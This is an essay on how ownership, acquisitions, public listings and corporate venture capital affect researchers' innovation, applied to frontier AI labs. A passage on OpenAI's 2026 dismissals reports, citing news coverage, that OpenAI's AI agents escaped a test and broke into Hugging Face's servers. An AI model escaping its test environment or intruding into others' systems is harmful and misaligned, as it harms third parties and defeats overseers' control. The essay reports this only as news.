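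Rajan and Zingales argue that easier access to finance has given employees more power, because a team can now raise money and buy its own equipment. They cite a finding that the founders of 71% of the companies in the Inc 500, a list of fast-growing young firms, were pursuing an opportunity created by their previous employer. Discovery Loop shows that a few AI researchers can do the same. But few others could raise as much, and a team that leaves without money for chips may be unable to test its ideas at full scale.

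Owners can also defend themselves by paying people in shares that vest over several years, or by organising the work so that it doesn't depend on any one person. Rajan and Zingales add that a company that innovates fast enough is hard to copy, because the technology a departing group takes with it may be obsolete by the time the group has built its own organisation. They also suggest that some mergers between competitors are attempts to regain power over employees rather than over customers. If so, companies may sometimes merge in order to eliminate a competing employer, an effect that Fulghieri and Sevilir treat as a drawback of mergers.

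### What scientists give up for freedom

Scientists' job offers give some idea of what this freedom is worth to them. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) is the final version of Scott Stern's study, which Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein used to estimate the cost of directing scientists. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre. His main sample has 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom received more than one.

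Stern compared the job offers that the same scientist received and found that those with more scientific freedom paid less. The pattern also holds among jobs outside universities. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, puts the difference at about 20% of salary. Stern measured freedom by whether scientists could publish, how strongly the employer encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their earlier research. Jobs with more freedom did not pay less when he compared different people, but that comparison is misleading because employers offer the best scientists both more freedom and more money.

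The sample is small, though, and young biologists may be a poor guide to AI researchers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after AI researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who already has that much money might give up far more than a fifth of it to choose their own work.

Williams also points out that Stern's results don't show why scientists want to publish. They may enjoy it, or they may want a public record that will help them get their next job. An owner that lets them publish saves on salaries at first in either case, but if they want to impress other employers, the owner later has to match better outside offers.

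Some people at OpenAI objected to limits on what they could publish. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. No acquirer imposed these limits, so a lab's independence does not guarantee that its researchers can publish.

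### What OpenAI's staff could and could not change

In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft and demanding the board's resignation. Their power resembled Maurice Saatchi's, but it depended on their acting together. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that one researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, refused to sign, and a few refusals did not change the outcome.

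By 2026 a much smaller group seemed able to influence the company. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a $25 million donation to a political group that favours the AI industry after some researchers openly criticised the group. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

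OpenAI explained the change differently. A spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate, but its policy positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the AI companies also said executives were adapting to a political backlash. The company may therefore have already had other reasons to do what the researchers were pushing for.

On 1 October 2026, the day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI had also dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he was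 dismissed for sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter in which the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

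OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say exactly what the three had done, so outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts. On either account, OpenAI's managers used their formal authority over individual researchers. The threat of a mass departure had stopped the board in 2023, but no such threat stopped the managers this time. The three also wrote that they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If they are right, researchers now have less reason to trust a promise of autonomy from OpenAI, even if the company had good grounds to act.

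### Influence over policy and freedom to choose research

Researchers' influence over a company's political positions probably has a different source from their freedom to choose research. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a researcher has real authority because she knows more than the owner about the projects. Executives know at least as much as researchers about a bill in California, so researchers' influence over the company's position on it more likely comes from being hard to replace.

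Researchers can also unite over policy more easily than over research. Curi mentions a petition on the pace of AI development that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed. Signing it took nothing away from their colleagues. But chips that go to one team are not available to another, so if a team threatens to leave over its share of the chips, its colleagues may be happy to see it go.

A company might even give way on policy to keep control of research. Aghion and Tirole show that an owner that must keep its staff content should give up the decisions that matter a lot to them and little to the owner. For an AI company, a political donation fits that description much better than the choice of its next large training run. A lab's researchers could therefore strongly influence its public positions while managers decided nearly everything about the researchers' work.

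Managers at OpenAI decide how to organise research. In 2026 they broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. One argument for the move is that engineers may find it harder to ignore analysts who work beside them than warnings from a separate team. Repeated reorganisations have reportedly frustrated staff, however. The reorganisation also does not show who chooses the projects, because managers who move a team may still approve most of what its members propose.

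Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to find out who has real authority, such as asking employees, checking whose preferences a decision matches, and counting how often superiors overrule their staff. For a frontier lab, a useful measure would be the share of computing power that goes to projects researchers started themselves, before and after a change of owner. Counting refusals would be less reliable because researchers who expect a refusal tend not to ask.

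## Do researchers invent less after losing ownership?

Outsiders can rarely see how a frontier lab allocates its chips, so the best evidence on ownership comes from other kinds of research. Some of the cleanest tests come from universities in Europe, where several countries used to let professors own their inventions even when the public paid for the research. Norway, Germany and Finland ended this rule, called the professor's privilege, in the 2000s and gave most of the rights to the universities. The professors kept the same jobs, colleagues and equipment, so changes in their behaviour are easier to attribute to ownership than they would be after a company takeover.

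### Professors who lost their patent rights

Norway ended the professor's privilege in January 2003. University researchers, who had owned their inventions outright, now typically kept about a third of the income. Using records of Norwegian workers, firms and patents, Hvide and Jones (2018) found in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* that university researchers started companies and patented inventions at half the earlier rate after the change. The quality of both the companies and the patents also fell, whereas average quality should have risen if researchers had merely dropped their least promising ideas.

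Norway has few university start-ups in any one year, so a similar change in Germany in February 2002 provides useful further evidence. Czarnitzki, Doherr and colleagues, in *Individual Versus Institutional Ownership of University-Discovered Inventions*, compared German professors with researchers at public institutes, who had never owned their inventions. The sample has about 108,000 yearly records of individual researchers from 1995 to 2008. The table shows how professors' patents changed relative to the institutes' patents. Citation-weighted patent counts give more weight to patents that later patents cite.

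| | All professors | Professors with industry ties | Professors without industry ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | −18% | −26% | +39% |
| Citation-weighted patents | −27% | −25% | No significant change |

These percentages are approximate readings of the regression results. An exact conversion gives −17%, −23% and +48% for the first row.

Czarnitzki and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to the number of parties sharing the income. Before the reform, a professor and a company bargained over an invention. Afterwards, the university joined the bargaining and took a share, much as the skipper does in Hart and Moore's yacht example. In return, the university paid for the patent and helped find a company that could use the invention.

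Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone in the bargain gets an equal share of an invention's value. Before the reform, the professor decides whether to patent and gets half the value. A professor who already knows a suitable company spends 20 on the patent and the deal, and so patents anything worth at least 40. A professor who must first find a company spends 60, and so patents only inventions worth at least 120. After the reform, the university decides. It gets a third of the value and spends 25, so it patents anything worth at least 75. As a result, professors with industry ties no longer get patents on inventions worth between 40 and 75, while professors without ties gain patents on inventions worth between 75 and 120.

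Nobody in this example invents less. The German comparison also controls for each researcher's publications, so it measures how readily discoveries became patents, not how many discoveries researchers made. The average number of papers per professor rose after the reform, as it did at the institutes.

However, the patents lost by professors with industry ties seem to have been about as important as the rest, since these professors' citation-weighted patent total fell by about as much as their simple patent count. The example implies that they would have lost only their least valuable patents.

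The German reform did not reduce the number of start-ups as the Norwegian one did. A later paper, *Knowledge Creates Markets* (Czarnitzki, Doherr and colleagues, 2016), counted the companies that academic inventors founded. University researchers started about 46 a year before the reform and 43 after it, while the institutes' researchers started about 29 a year in both periods. The government had hoped for an increase and spent €46.2 million on new agencies to help universities sell their inventions, but the study found no measurable effect.

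The difference may come from who held the German patents. Before 2002, companies owned about three-quarters of professors' patents, and a professor who had handed an invention to an established company could not easily start a new company based on it. The reform cut company-owned patents by about 53% but had no clear effect on patents that professors held personally, which were most closely associated with start-ups. So the reform mainly disrupted working relationships between professors and established companies. Everyone in the German sample had patented at some point, though, so the study may have missed effects on researchers who never did.

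Finland's reform took effect in 2007, but researchers knew about it beforehand. Ejermo and Toivanen, in *University invention and the abolishment of the professor's privilege in Finland*, found that patenting by individuals fell by at least 29%. The fall was 46% when they counted the period after the announcement as part of the reform. In Germany, too, the estimated fall is larger if the comparison leaves out the years when politicians were debating the change. Researchers may therefore respond as soon as they expect to lose ownership, and a lab's staff could do the same if they hear that a sale is likely.

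The quality of the universities' own patents also fell. Martinez and Sterzi found in *Giving universities the rights to academics' inventions has backfired* that later patents cited university-owned patents much less in countries that had ended the privilege. They saw no such fall for company-owned patents, or for university-owned patents in countries that had kept their rules.

These reforms are good evidence that taking ownership away from inventors hurts innovation. They are weaker evidence about the effects of selling a lab, because the universities that became owners had little to contribute. Most German universities had hardly any experience of selling technology and mainly helped with patents, and universities do not usually turn inventions into products themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the partner that gains ownership invests more, which can make up for the researchers' reduced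 effort. A cloud company that buys a lab can supply chips and customers.

In Kusterer and Schmitz's laboratory experiment, 576 participants played either a research unit or a customer, and each side could invest to raise the chance of an innovation. If the innovation succeeded, the two sides bargained over the revenue. Ownership affected both the investments and the split, as the model predicts. Communication made customers less reluctant to give up ownership, although Kusterer and Schmitz wrote in an earlier version of the paper that it helped only "somewhat".

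The experiment isolates the effect of ownership better than any reform could. But its participants invest by giving up money, so the result does not show that people who own an idea think harder about it or choose more ambitious problems.

### Inventors whose companies were bought

Studies of takeovers measure the effect of the change of owner together with everything else the buyer does. The buyer may close laboratories, cancel projects or replace managers, all of which can affect research. Most of the inventors in these studies also had little ownership to lose, because their employer already held their patents.

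Holger Ernst and Jan Vitt published an early study in 2000, *The influence of corporate acquisitions on the behaviour of key inventors*. They followed the most important inventors at acquired companies and found that many left or patented much less.

*Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation*, by Ornaghi and Cassi, uses far more data. They followed the careers of drug company inventors from 1978 to 2015 through European patent records and checked some against LinkedIn. They matched each inventor at an acquired company with one who had a similar record at a company that had not merged, which let them separate three groups.

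- **Inventors who stopped patenting.** A takeover raised the chance of this by between 7.6 and 17.5 percentage points. Each of these inventors would otherwise have produced about two more patents, more than 30% of their expected future output.
- **Inventors who moved to another employer.** The chance of moving rose by between 12.2 and 18.9 percentage points. These inventors also produced about two fewer patents than similar people elsewhere, a fall of about 30%.
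- **Inventors who stayed.** They produced nearly one patent fewer each.

The most productive inventors were normally less likely than others to stop patenting, but a takeover made them, like other inventors, more likely to stop patenting or leave. This counts against the idea that buyers were simply keeping the best people and letting the others go.

Ownership alone doesn't easily explain why inventors who moved to new employers patented less. If weak incentives at the acquirer had caused the fall, moving should have reversed it. These inventors may have lost colleagues, equipment or projects that they could not replace. When Glaxo bought Wellcome in the mid-1990s, for example, it closed Wellcome's main British research site, which had 1,500 staff. An AI researcher who leaves after a sale may likewise need time to become productive with unfamiliar code and a new team.

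Patent records also understate some inventors' contributions. An inventor who becomes a research manager may stop patenting but still improve other people's work. Ornaghi and Cassi count such a person as having left innovation.

### Comparing completed mergers with failed ones

Companies do not choose acquisition targets at random. A buyer might pick a firm that has just developed its best idea, and that firm's later inventions would probably have been less impressive even without the acquisition. Seru's study, which found a 60% fall in novelty after mergers between unrelated businesses, was designed to account for this.

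Seru compared acquired firms with firms whose friendly mergers had fallen through. He read news reports about each failed merger and kept only those that seemed to have collapsed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. Buyers had wanted both groups of firms, so later differences between them are more likely to result from the merger.

He then followed individual inventors. In the firms that merged, the impact of an average inventor's work fell by more than half. Many inventors left these firms, but inventors left the firms whose mergers failed at a similar rate, so most of the decline came from people becoming less productive, not from departures. Koh and colleagues also compared completed and withdrawn mergers. They found that the acquired firms became less innovative, but they also report gains in research productivity after mergers.

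The takeovers may have driven some staff away even though departure rates were similar. A failed bid can also unsettle staff, who may spend months expecting a new owner and looking for other jobs. Seru's comparison would then understate the number of departures that a takeover causes.

Part of the fall in novelty may also have been deliberate, because acquirers may have moved their more uncertain research to outside partners. After the mergers, they set up more alliances and joint ventures with other firms, and about 40% of the effect came from cases where they did so. Seru found no difference in market value or accounting performance between the two groups. Moving research to partners would be bad for the acquired inventors but less harmful to innovation as a whole. According to the published abstract, conglomerates with more novel research tend to let their divisions control research budgets.

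The design depends on Seru's judgement about why each merger failed. It also measures novelty by citations from later patents, and these citations may fall if inventors start working on problems that matter mainly to their new owner.

There is some evidence that they do. Bena, Erel and colleagues, in *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, compared the text of patents by the same lead inventors before and after mergers. The acquired inventors' patents became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to those of the acquirer's inventors. This fits the argument that common ownership protects specific investments, but the result would be the same if acquirers told inventors what to work on. In an AI lab, adapting a model to the acquirer's chips might be very valuable to the acquirer but of little interest to anyone else.

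### Fewer employers to choose from

In *Monopolizing Minds*, He and Xue (2025) tested Fulghieri and Sevilir's argument that a merger can weaken inventors' incentives by removing a competing employer. They studied about 3,300 mergers between innovative American firms from 2005 to 2017. Their US Census Bureau records cover the patents, earnings and job changes of 21,500 inventors at acquired firms and 109,000 at acquirers.

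The test separates inventors by how much a merger was likely to reduce their choice of employer. Highly exposed inventors worked in fields that already had few employers and where the merger was likely to concentrate jobs further. After the merger, highly exposed inventors at acquired firms produced 0.13 fewer patents a year than less exposed colleagues, a fall of about 20% from the average. At the acquirers, highly exposed inventors produced 0.10 fewer, a fall of about 15%.

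The acquirers' inventors are the more revealing group because their employer had not been sold. If their output fell nearly as much as that of the acquired inventors, a change of owner can't be the main reason for this part of the decline.

Other results are consistent with this. Five years after a merger, highly exposed inventors at acquired firms earned 10% less than similar inventors elsewhere, while their less exposed colleagues earned 4% less. The highly exposed inventors were also 5% less likely to leave, while their less exposed colleagues were 5% more likely to. He and Xue found no similar effect when mergers failed. Spin-offs, which create a new employer, appeared to have the opposite effect, but there were too few for the result to be statistically significant.

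Inventors' productivity rose after some mergers, especially at acquired firms whose earlier patents complemented the acquirer's. But across all the mergers, the loss from weaker bargaining power was larger than this gain.

| Study | Compared with | How many inventors left | What happened to those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornaghi and Cassi | Similar inventors at firms that did not merge | Many more | Nearly one patent fewer each |
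| Seru | Inventors at firms whose mergers failed | About the same | Average impact fell by more than half, mostly because people became less productive |
| He and Xue | Similar inventors with no merger | Fewer if they had little choice of employer, more if they had a wider choice | Accounted for most of the lost patents |

He and Xue's results help explain why the studies disagree about departures but agree about the people who stay. Unhappy inventors leave if another firm wants them; otherwise they stay and have less reason to put in extra effort.

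Only a few organisations can train a frontier model, so many AI researchers are in the highly exposed group. If two frontier labs merged, researchers at both would probably lose bargaining power.

### What the buyer does with the lab

In *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* (2006), Srikanth Paruchuri, Atul Nerkar and Donald Hambrick studied nearly 4,000 inventors at acquired drug companies. Inventors patented less when the buyer absorbed their company into its own organisation. Patenting fell most among inventors who had been central in the old company and lost that standing in the new one, and among those whose expertise was far from the buyer's. This fits Hart and Moore's warning about labs built around one scientist, although the cause here is lost status rather than lost control of an asset.

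In *The Impact of Acquisitions on the Productivity of Inventors at Semiconductor Firms* (2007), Rahul Kapoor and Kwanghui Lim found that acquired inventors became less productive than those at companies that stayed independent, and that their productivity moved towards that of the acquirer's own inventors. Holmström's argument about large firms implies something similar. If rules, weak rewards and layers of approval hold back the acquirer's own researchers, they should eventually hold back the acquired ones too.

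A buyer could avoid some of the disruption by leaving the lab alone, but would find it harder to coordinate the lab's research with its own products. *Organizing for Innovation* (2006), by Phanish Puranam, Harbir Singh and Maurizio Zollo, examined this choice among large companies that bought small technology firms. Absorbing a firm made new products less likely if the firm had not launched a product before the sale. It also hurt more experienced firms at first, but this effect faded. The result matches the model in which Aghion and colleagues recommend freedom for early research and direction for work close to a product. An acquirer would therefore have more reason to leave Ineffable Intelligence alone than to do the same with a lab that already sells a popular chatbot.

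Leaving an acquired lab alone can also reduce innovation if it keeps the lab's researchers apart from the acquirer's. Ornaghi and Cassi found that among inventors who stayed, patenting fell mostly for those who did not work with the acquirer's inventors and very little for those who did. In *Inter-Firm Inventor Collaboration and Path-Breaking Innovation*, Li and Wang followed inventors through mergers from 1976 to 2019 and found that joint teams produced more path-breaking patents than teams from only one of the companies.

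Managers probably put their best people and most promising projects into joint teams, so collaboration may explain only part of those teams' success. Still, these findings suggest that integration is not simply harmful. Researchers can benefit from new colleagues even if new managers make them worse off. An acquirer could also encourage joint projects without taking over the lab's budget or its choice of research.

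### Roche and Genentech

The Swiss drug company Roche bought Genentech, a Californian biotechnology firm, in stages. In 1990 it paid $2.1 billion for a 60% stake, and part of the money went into Genentech. Genentech kept its own management, research programme and stock market listing. Roche bought the remaining shares in 1999 but sold some to the public again within weeks. In 2009 it paid about $47 billion for the 44% it did not own, and it has owned the whole company since.

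Genentech did very well while Roche was its majority owner, bringing the cancer drugs Herceptin and Avastin to market in 1998 and 2004. Roche had the votes to overrule Genentech's managers throughout this period, so the case shows that a lab can thrive for a long time under an owner with formal authority. Outside shareholders may have helped to protect the lab. Roche could not move money or projects out of Genentech without answering to them, and Genentech's independent directors rejected Roche's first offer for the remaining shares in 2008.

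The listing also let Genentech pay its scientists in shares whose value depended on Genentech's own results. General Motors had tried to do this for EDS with a special class of its own shares, but Genentech's shares were a claim on a separate company with its own board. The 2009 purchase eliminated Genentech's shares. During the takeover battle, Genentech set up a retention plan for nearly all its employees, which suggests that the board took seriously the risk that they would leave.

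Roche then kept Genentech's early research as a unit separate from Roche's, with its own leadership. Genentech's chief executive, Arthur Levinson, stepped down but stayed as chairman. Susan Desmond-Hellmann, who ran product development, left in 2009 to lead the University of California, San Francisco. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a senior research executive, left in 2011 to lead Rockefeller University. But Richard Scheller, who led the research unit, stayed for more than five years.

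These departures are weak evidence that scientists lost their motivation, since either university post would have attracted a successful executive from any company. Drug approvals are not much better evidence. Genentech launched several important drugs after 2009, but a drug often takes ten years or more to develop, so the first of them came from research that began before the full purchase. The immunotherapy Tecentriq, which US regulators approved in 2016, shows that the unit continued to take projects through to approval, but not how many drugs Genentech would have developed if it had kept its own shares and outside shareholders.

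### Selling shares to the public

A lab that needs more money can list its shares on a stock market instead of selling itself to a technology company. The lab stays independent, but its founders and staff own a smaller part of it, and thousands of investors start to follow its results.

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared firms that went public with firms that applied to list and then withdrew, because firms that list may differ from firms that stay private. Many firms withdraw when the stock market falls soon after they apply. These market movements have little to do with any one firm's research, so Bernstein used them to estimate the effect of listing itself.

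Firms that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but the quality of their own inventions, measured by citations, fell by about 40%. Some of their most skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less important work. The firms partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from other companies.

The results for these firms look much like those of Seru's takeovers, even though no acquirer took control of them, merged their laboratories with its own or removed a competing employer. Some of the harm that people attribute to acquirers may therefore come from what a listing and a sale have in common. Both turn shares into money, which makes it easier for early employees to leave, and both put managers under new pressure to show results.

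Bernstein found a smaller decline in firms where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore better protected from shareholders. Founders of an AI lab could get similar protection from shares with extra votes, but they would then have less reason to listen to investors who had noticed a mistake.

Higher pay does not seem to prevent the decline. He and Xue cite evidence that inventors earn more but innovate less both after their employer goes public and after they move from a young firm to an established one.

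A fair test of a sale compares it with what the lab could otherwise have done. A growing lab may not be able to stay small and private, with its researchers holding most of the shares. If its real alternative is going public, the acquirer should be blamed only for the harm that going public would have avoided.

### What carries over to AI labs

AI labs keep many of their methods secret, so a fall in a lab's patents after a sale would be weak evidence about its research. The German results could come largely from changes in who filed for patents and why. Norway's fall in start-ups is more relevant, since starting a company takes years of effort whether or not anyone files a patent.

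AI researchers also differ from the Norwegian professors, who had owned their inventions outright. Most researchers at frontier labs have already signed their inventions over to their employer. What they can lose in a sale is their shares in the lab and any influence that came with them. Founders with large stakes are more like the professors, so the university reforms are a better guide to how founders might react than to how other staff would.

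The shares can be worth far more than an ordinary salary, and how the acquirer pays for them may affect research more than the change of owner does. Suppose a researcher has shares worth $20 million when an acquirer buys her lab. It pays her $8 million at once and $4 million a year for the next three years if she stays, regardless of what she invents. Before the sale, an idea that raised the lab's value by 5% would have made her shares worth $1 million more, but after the sale the same idea wouldn't increase her remaining payments.

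Such a deal would produce Seru's pattern, with few extra departures but less inventive work from the people who stay. The acquirer could tie the payments to research results, but it would then face Holmström's problem of rewarding work that depends heavily on luck. It could also pay in its own shares, which would still link her income to her work, but much more weakly.

Many of the departures might come only when the payments end, so an acquirer that checked on its new lab after two years might find nearly everyone still there and conclude too early that the sale had done no harm. Ornaghi and Cassi cite a 2022 study by Weiyi Ng and Toby Stuart, which found that employees who joined American technology companies through an acquisition left more often than regular hires. The difference was larger among senior and highly paid staff.

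## How corporate venture capital affects young firms' innovation

A lab that needs money can sell a minority stake to a large company and stay independent. Frontier labs have done this too recently for anyone to measure the effect on their research, but American companies have run corporate venture capital funds since the 1960s. Several studies compare innovation at start-ups that had a corporate investor with innovation at start-ups funded only by independent venture capital firms, which are purely financial investors. These studies don't compare minority stakes with takeovers.

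### How the two kinds of investor differ

An independent fund usually has to wind up after ten years, or twelve with an extension. Its managers typically take 20% of the profits and a yearly fee of 2% of the fund. A corporate fund is a subsidiary that draws money from its parent company and has no fixed end date. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) cites a survey in which 68% of corporate funds gave their managers no share of the profits. Most of these managers earned a salary and a bonus that depended on the parent's results.

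Managers on these terms have less reason to hurry a start-up towards a sale, and they can ask the parent's engineers what the start-up's technology is worth. The parent may also hope to learn about a new technology, or to find products that work well with its own. But if a start-up's success would reduce the parent's sales, a manager whose bonus depends on the parent has a reason to hold the start-up back. In a model by the economist Thomas Hellmann, founders of such start-ups turn to independent funds because they fear this conflict.

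Even a small stake can carry valuable rights. *Dancing with the Giants* (Wang, 2024) cites a survey in which about half of corporate venture managers required early notice of any takeover bid for the start-up, and another 12% required a right of first refusal. A right of first refusal can reduce the value of the founders' shares, because other buyers may not bother to prepare a bid that the investor can match.

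### How much more these firms patent

Chemmanur and colleagues studied 2,129 venture-backed American firms that went public between 1980 and 2004. At least one corporate fund had invested in 462 of them.

| Average | With a corporate investor | With independent investors only |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Later citations per patent | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Age at first venture investment | 2.1 years | 5.1 years |
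| R&D spending in the year of listing, as a share of assets | 14% | 9% |

The firms with a corporate investor were younger and less profitable than those without one, so the investors were not simply choosing mature companies with long patent records. After accounting for size, industry, R&D spending and other differences, Chemmanur and colleagues found that these firms produced about 27% more patents in the three years before listing and 45% more in the four years beginning with the year of listing. Their patents also received about 18% more citations each in the earlier period and 13% more in the later one. These percentages are approximations based on differences in logarithms.

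To compare more similar firms, they matched each firm that had a corporate investor with three that did not, from the same industry and year of listing. Firms with a corporate investor still had about 24% more patents before listing and 41% more after. The gap in citations was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that these firms produced more patents is stronger than the evidence that they produced better ones. The firms were also matched on their finances in the year of listing. By then, the corporate investor had often been involved for years and might already have affected those finances.

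In a second test, Chemmanur and colleagues looked at all start-ups with venture capital, including those that failed or never listed. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in two groups rather than their levels, to test whether a start-up's patenting grew faster after its first venture round if that round included a corporate investor. They found no difference after one year, a gap of about 2% after two years and a gap of 7.5% after five. Among the start-ups that eventually listed, the gap after five years was about 5%.

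These estimates are much smaller than the 45% from the first comparison. They measure something different, since they cover yearly patenting soon after the first investment, when many start-ups have no patents. But their design deals better with selection, the possibility that corporate investors pick firms that would have invented more anyway.

The second test can't rule out selection completely. The two groups' patenting followed similar paths before the first investment, which suggests that corporate investors didn't choose firms whose patenting was already rising quickly. However, a parent company's engineers might recognise a good idea years before it produces a patent. Chemmanur and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that selection explains the whole result. Founders are wary of corporate investors, and independent funds usually lead the rounds that corporate funds join, so corporate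 funds can't simply pick the best start-ups.

In an earlier draft, Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2011) also used the supply of corporate venture money in each industry to separate the investors' help from their choice of firms. They concluded that better selection was unlikely to explain the gap. But companies may put more venture money into an industry when it has many good ideas, which weakens the test.

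Since independent funds usually lead the rounds, the study mostly compares start-ups that had both kinds of investor with start-ups that had only one kind. Corporate funds also tended to join larger rounds. Some of the extra patents may therefore come from having more money, whoever provided it.

### Technological fit and tolerance of failure

Chemmanur and colleagues propose two reasons why a corporate investor might help a start-up innovate. One is technological fit, which they measured by whether the investor's parent company was in the same industry as the start-up. Start-ups with a parent in their own industry produced about 44% more patents before listing than those with only independent investors, and 62% more afterwards. Those with a parent in a different industry produced 31% more after listing, but the difference before listing was not statistically significant. Seru's study of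 mergers also found better results when the buyer was in a related business. But a parent in the same industry is also more likely to compete with the start-up.

Their other explanation is tolerance of failure, which should encourage people to try new methods, according to Manso's theory. They measured it by how long each investor had kept funding start-ups that eventually failed. Corporate funds continued for 2.62 years on average, two months longer than the 2.46 years for independent funds. The medians differed by only about four weeks. Allowing for the investors' experience and specialisation raised the estimated difference in averages to between 3.5 and 4.5 months.

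Start-ups with more tolerant investors produced more patents. When Chemmanur and colleagues accounted for tolerance, the gap in patents before listing shrank to about 17%, so tolerance may explain part of the advantage. But two extra months give a failing project little time to recover. A fund may also keep paying because its managers lose little by doing so, rather than because they understand that research takes time.

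The measure also covers only what investors do after they have chosen a start-up. A fund can be slow to abandon its failures but still avoid risky ideas when choosing what to fund. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls*, most corporations don't tolerate much risk. When one chief executive asked the head of the company's venture programme about its failure rate, the head proudly replied that it had had no failures. The article suggests that a programme where fewer than 30% of start-ups fail is probably too cautious.

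A corporate parent may also be patient because it can learn from a start-up that fails. Zhang (2025), in *From Failure to Innovation*, examined about 40,600 American start-ups whose venture investments had ended, about 7,800 of them with a corporate investor. Failed start-ups had more patents in fields new to the parent than successful ones did. Parents were especially likely to cite these unfamiliar patents, buy them and hire their inventors. They then tended to patent in neighbouring fields instead of the exact one in which the start-up had failed.

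An independent fund has little use for a failed start-up's patents, so it loses nearly everything when the start-up closes. A corporate parent has more use for them, so it loses less and has a reason to support risky research even if its managers dislike failure. Researchers at a start-up with a corporate parent also have a better chance of a job if the start-up closes.

### What a softer landing does to effort

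The prospect of that job can also reduce founders' incentive to succeed. Chemla and de Bettignies, in *Corporate Venture Capital*, model a corporate investor that can earn more than an independent fund by rehiring or refinancing the founder of a failed venture. In their model, a founder with a corporate investor works harder than an employee but less hard than a founder with independent funding. Other things being equal, the founder also gets fewer shares and less control than under independent funding.

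A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose success is worth 1 and the chance of success equals the researcher's effort, *e*. Effort costs the researcher *e*²/2, so their best choice of *e* is the difference between what they get from success and what they get from failure. After a failure, a company can rehire the researcher and use what they learned, which is worth 0.2 in total, but an independent fund can't do this.

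| | Employee | Founder with corporate investor | Founder with independent fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's payoff from success | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Researcher's payoff from failure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Effort | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total value, after subtracting the cost of effort | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

In this example, the corporate investor produces the most value because something useful survives a failure, even though its founder works less hard than the one backed by the independent fund. If nothing useful survived, the company would have no reason to rehire the founder. The founder's effort would then rise to 0.5, but total value would fall to 0.38, less than with the independent fund.

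This model is about how hard people work, while Manso's is about which method they try. If failure hurts founders less, they could work a little less hard but on a bolder idea. That would fit the finding that start-ups with a corporate investor patent more, even if their founders have weaker incentives to work hard.

De Bettignies and Chemla argue in *Corporate Venturing, Allocation of Talent, and Competition for Star Managers* (2008) that companies also use venture investments to recruit or keep talented people. Alphabet's stake in Discovery Loop may partly serve this purpose, since it maintains a link with four leading researchers whom Google could not keep as employees.

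### How long a corporate investor stays patient

Many corporate venture funds don't last long, although their lack of a fixed end date suggests that they can wait longer than independent funds. Ma (2020), in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, found that companies tend to start venture programmes after their own innovation has declined and close them when it recovers.

Ma studied 381 corporate venture capital programmes started by listed American companies between 1980 and 2006. In the three years before a company started one, its yearly patent applications fell by 7% on average, while those of other companies rose by 12%. Citations to its new patents fell by 10%, compared with a rise of 8% at other companies.

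To check whether bad managers had caused both the decline in research and a wasteful venture programme, Ma counted how often other companies still cited the older patents on which each company's research had built. For example, some of the expertise of a company that makes 14-inch disk drives becomes less useful when the industry moves to 8-inch drives, however good its managers are. Citations to these older patents fell by 29% in the three years before a company started a programme, compared with 8% at other companies. Measures of shareholders' control over managers did not predict which companies would start a programme.

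The programmes looked for start-ups that worked in technical fields similar to the parent company's but drew on different knowledge. After a parent invested, its chance of citing the start-up's work rose by about 20 percentage points more than in comparable pairs of companies. Parents had not cited these start-ups unusually often before investing, so they seem to have been learning something new.

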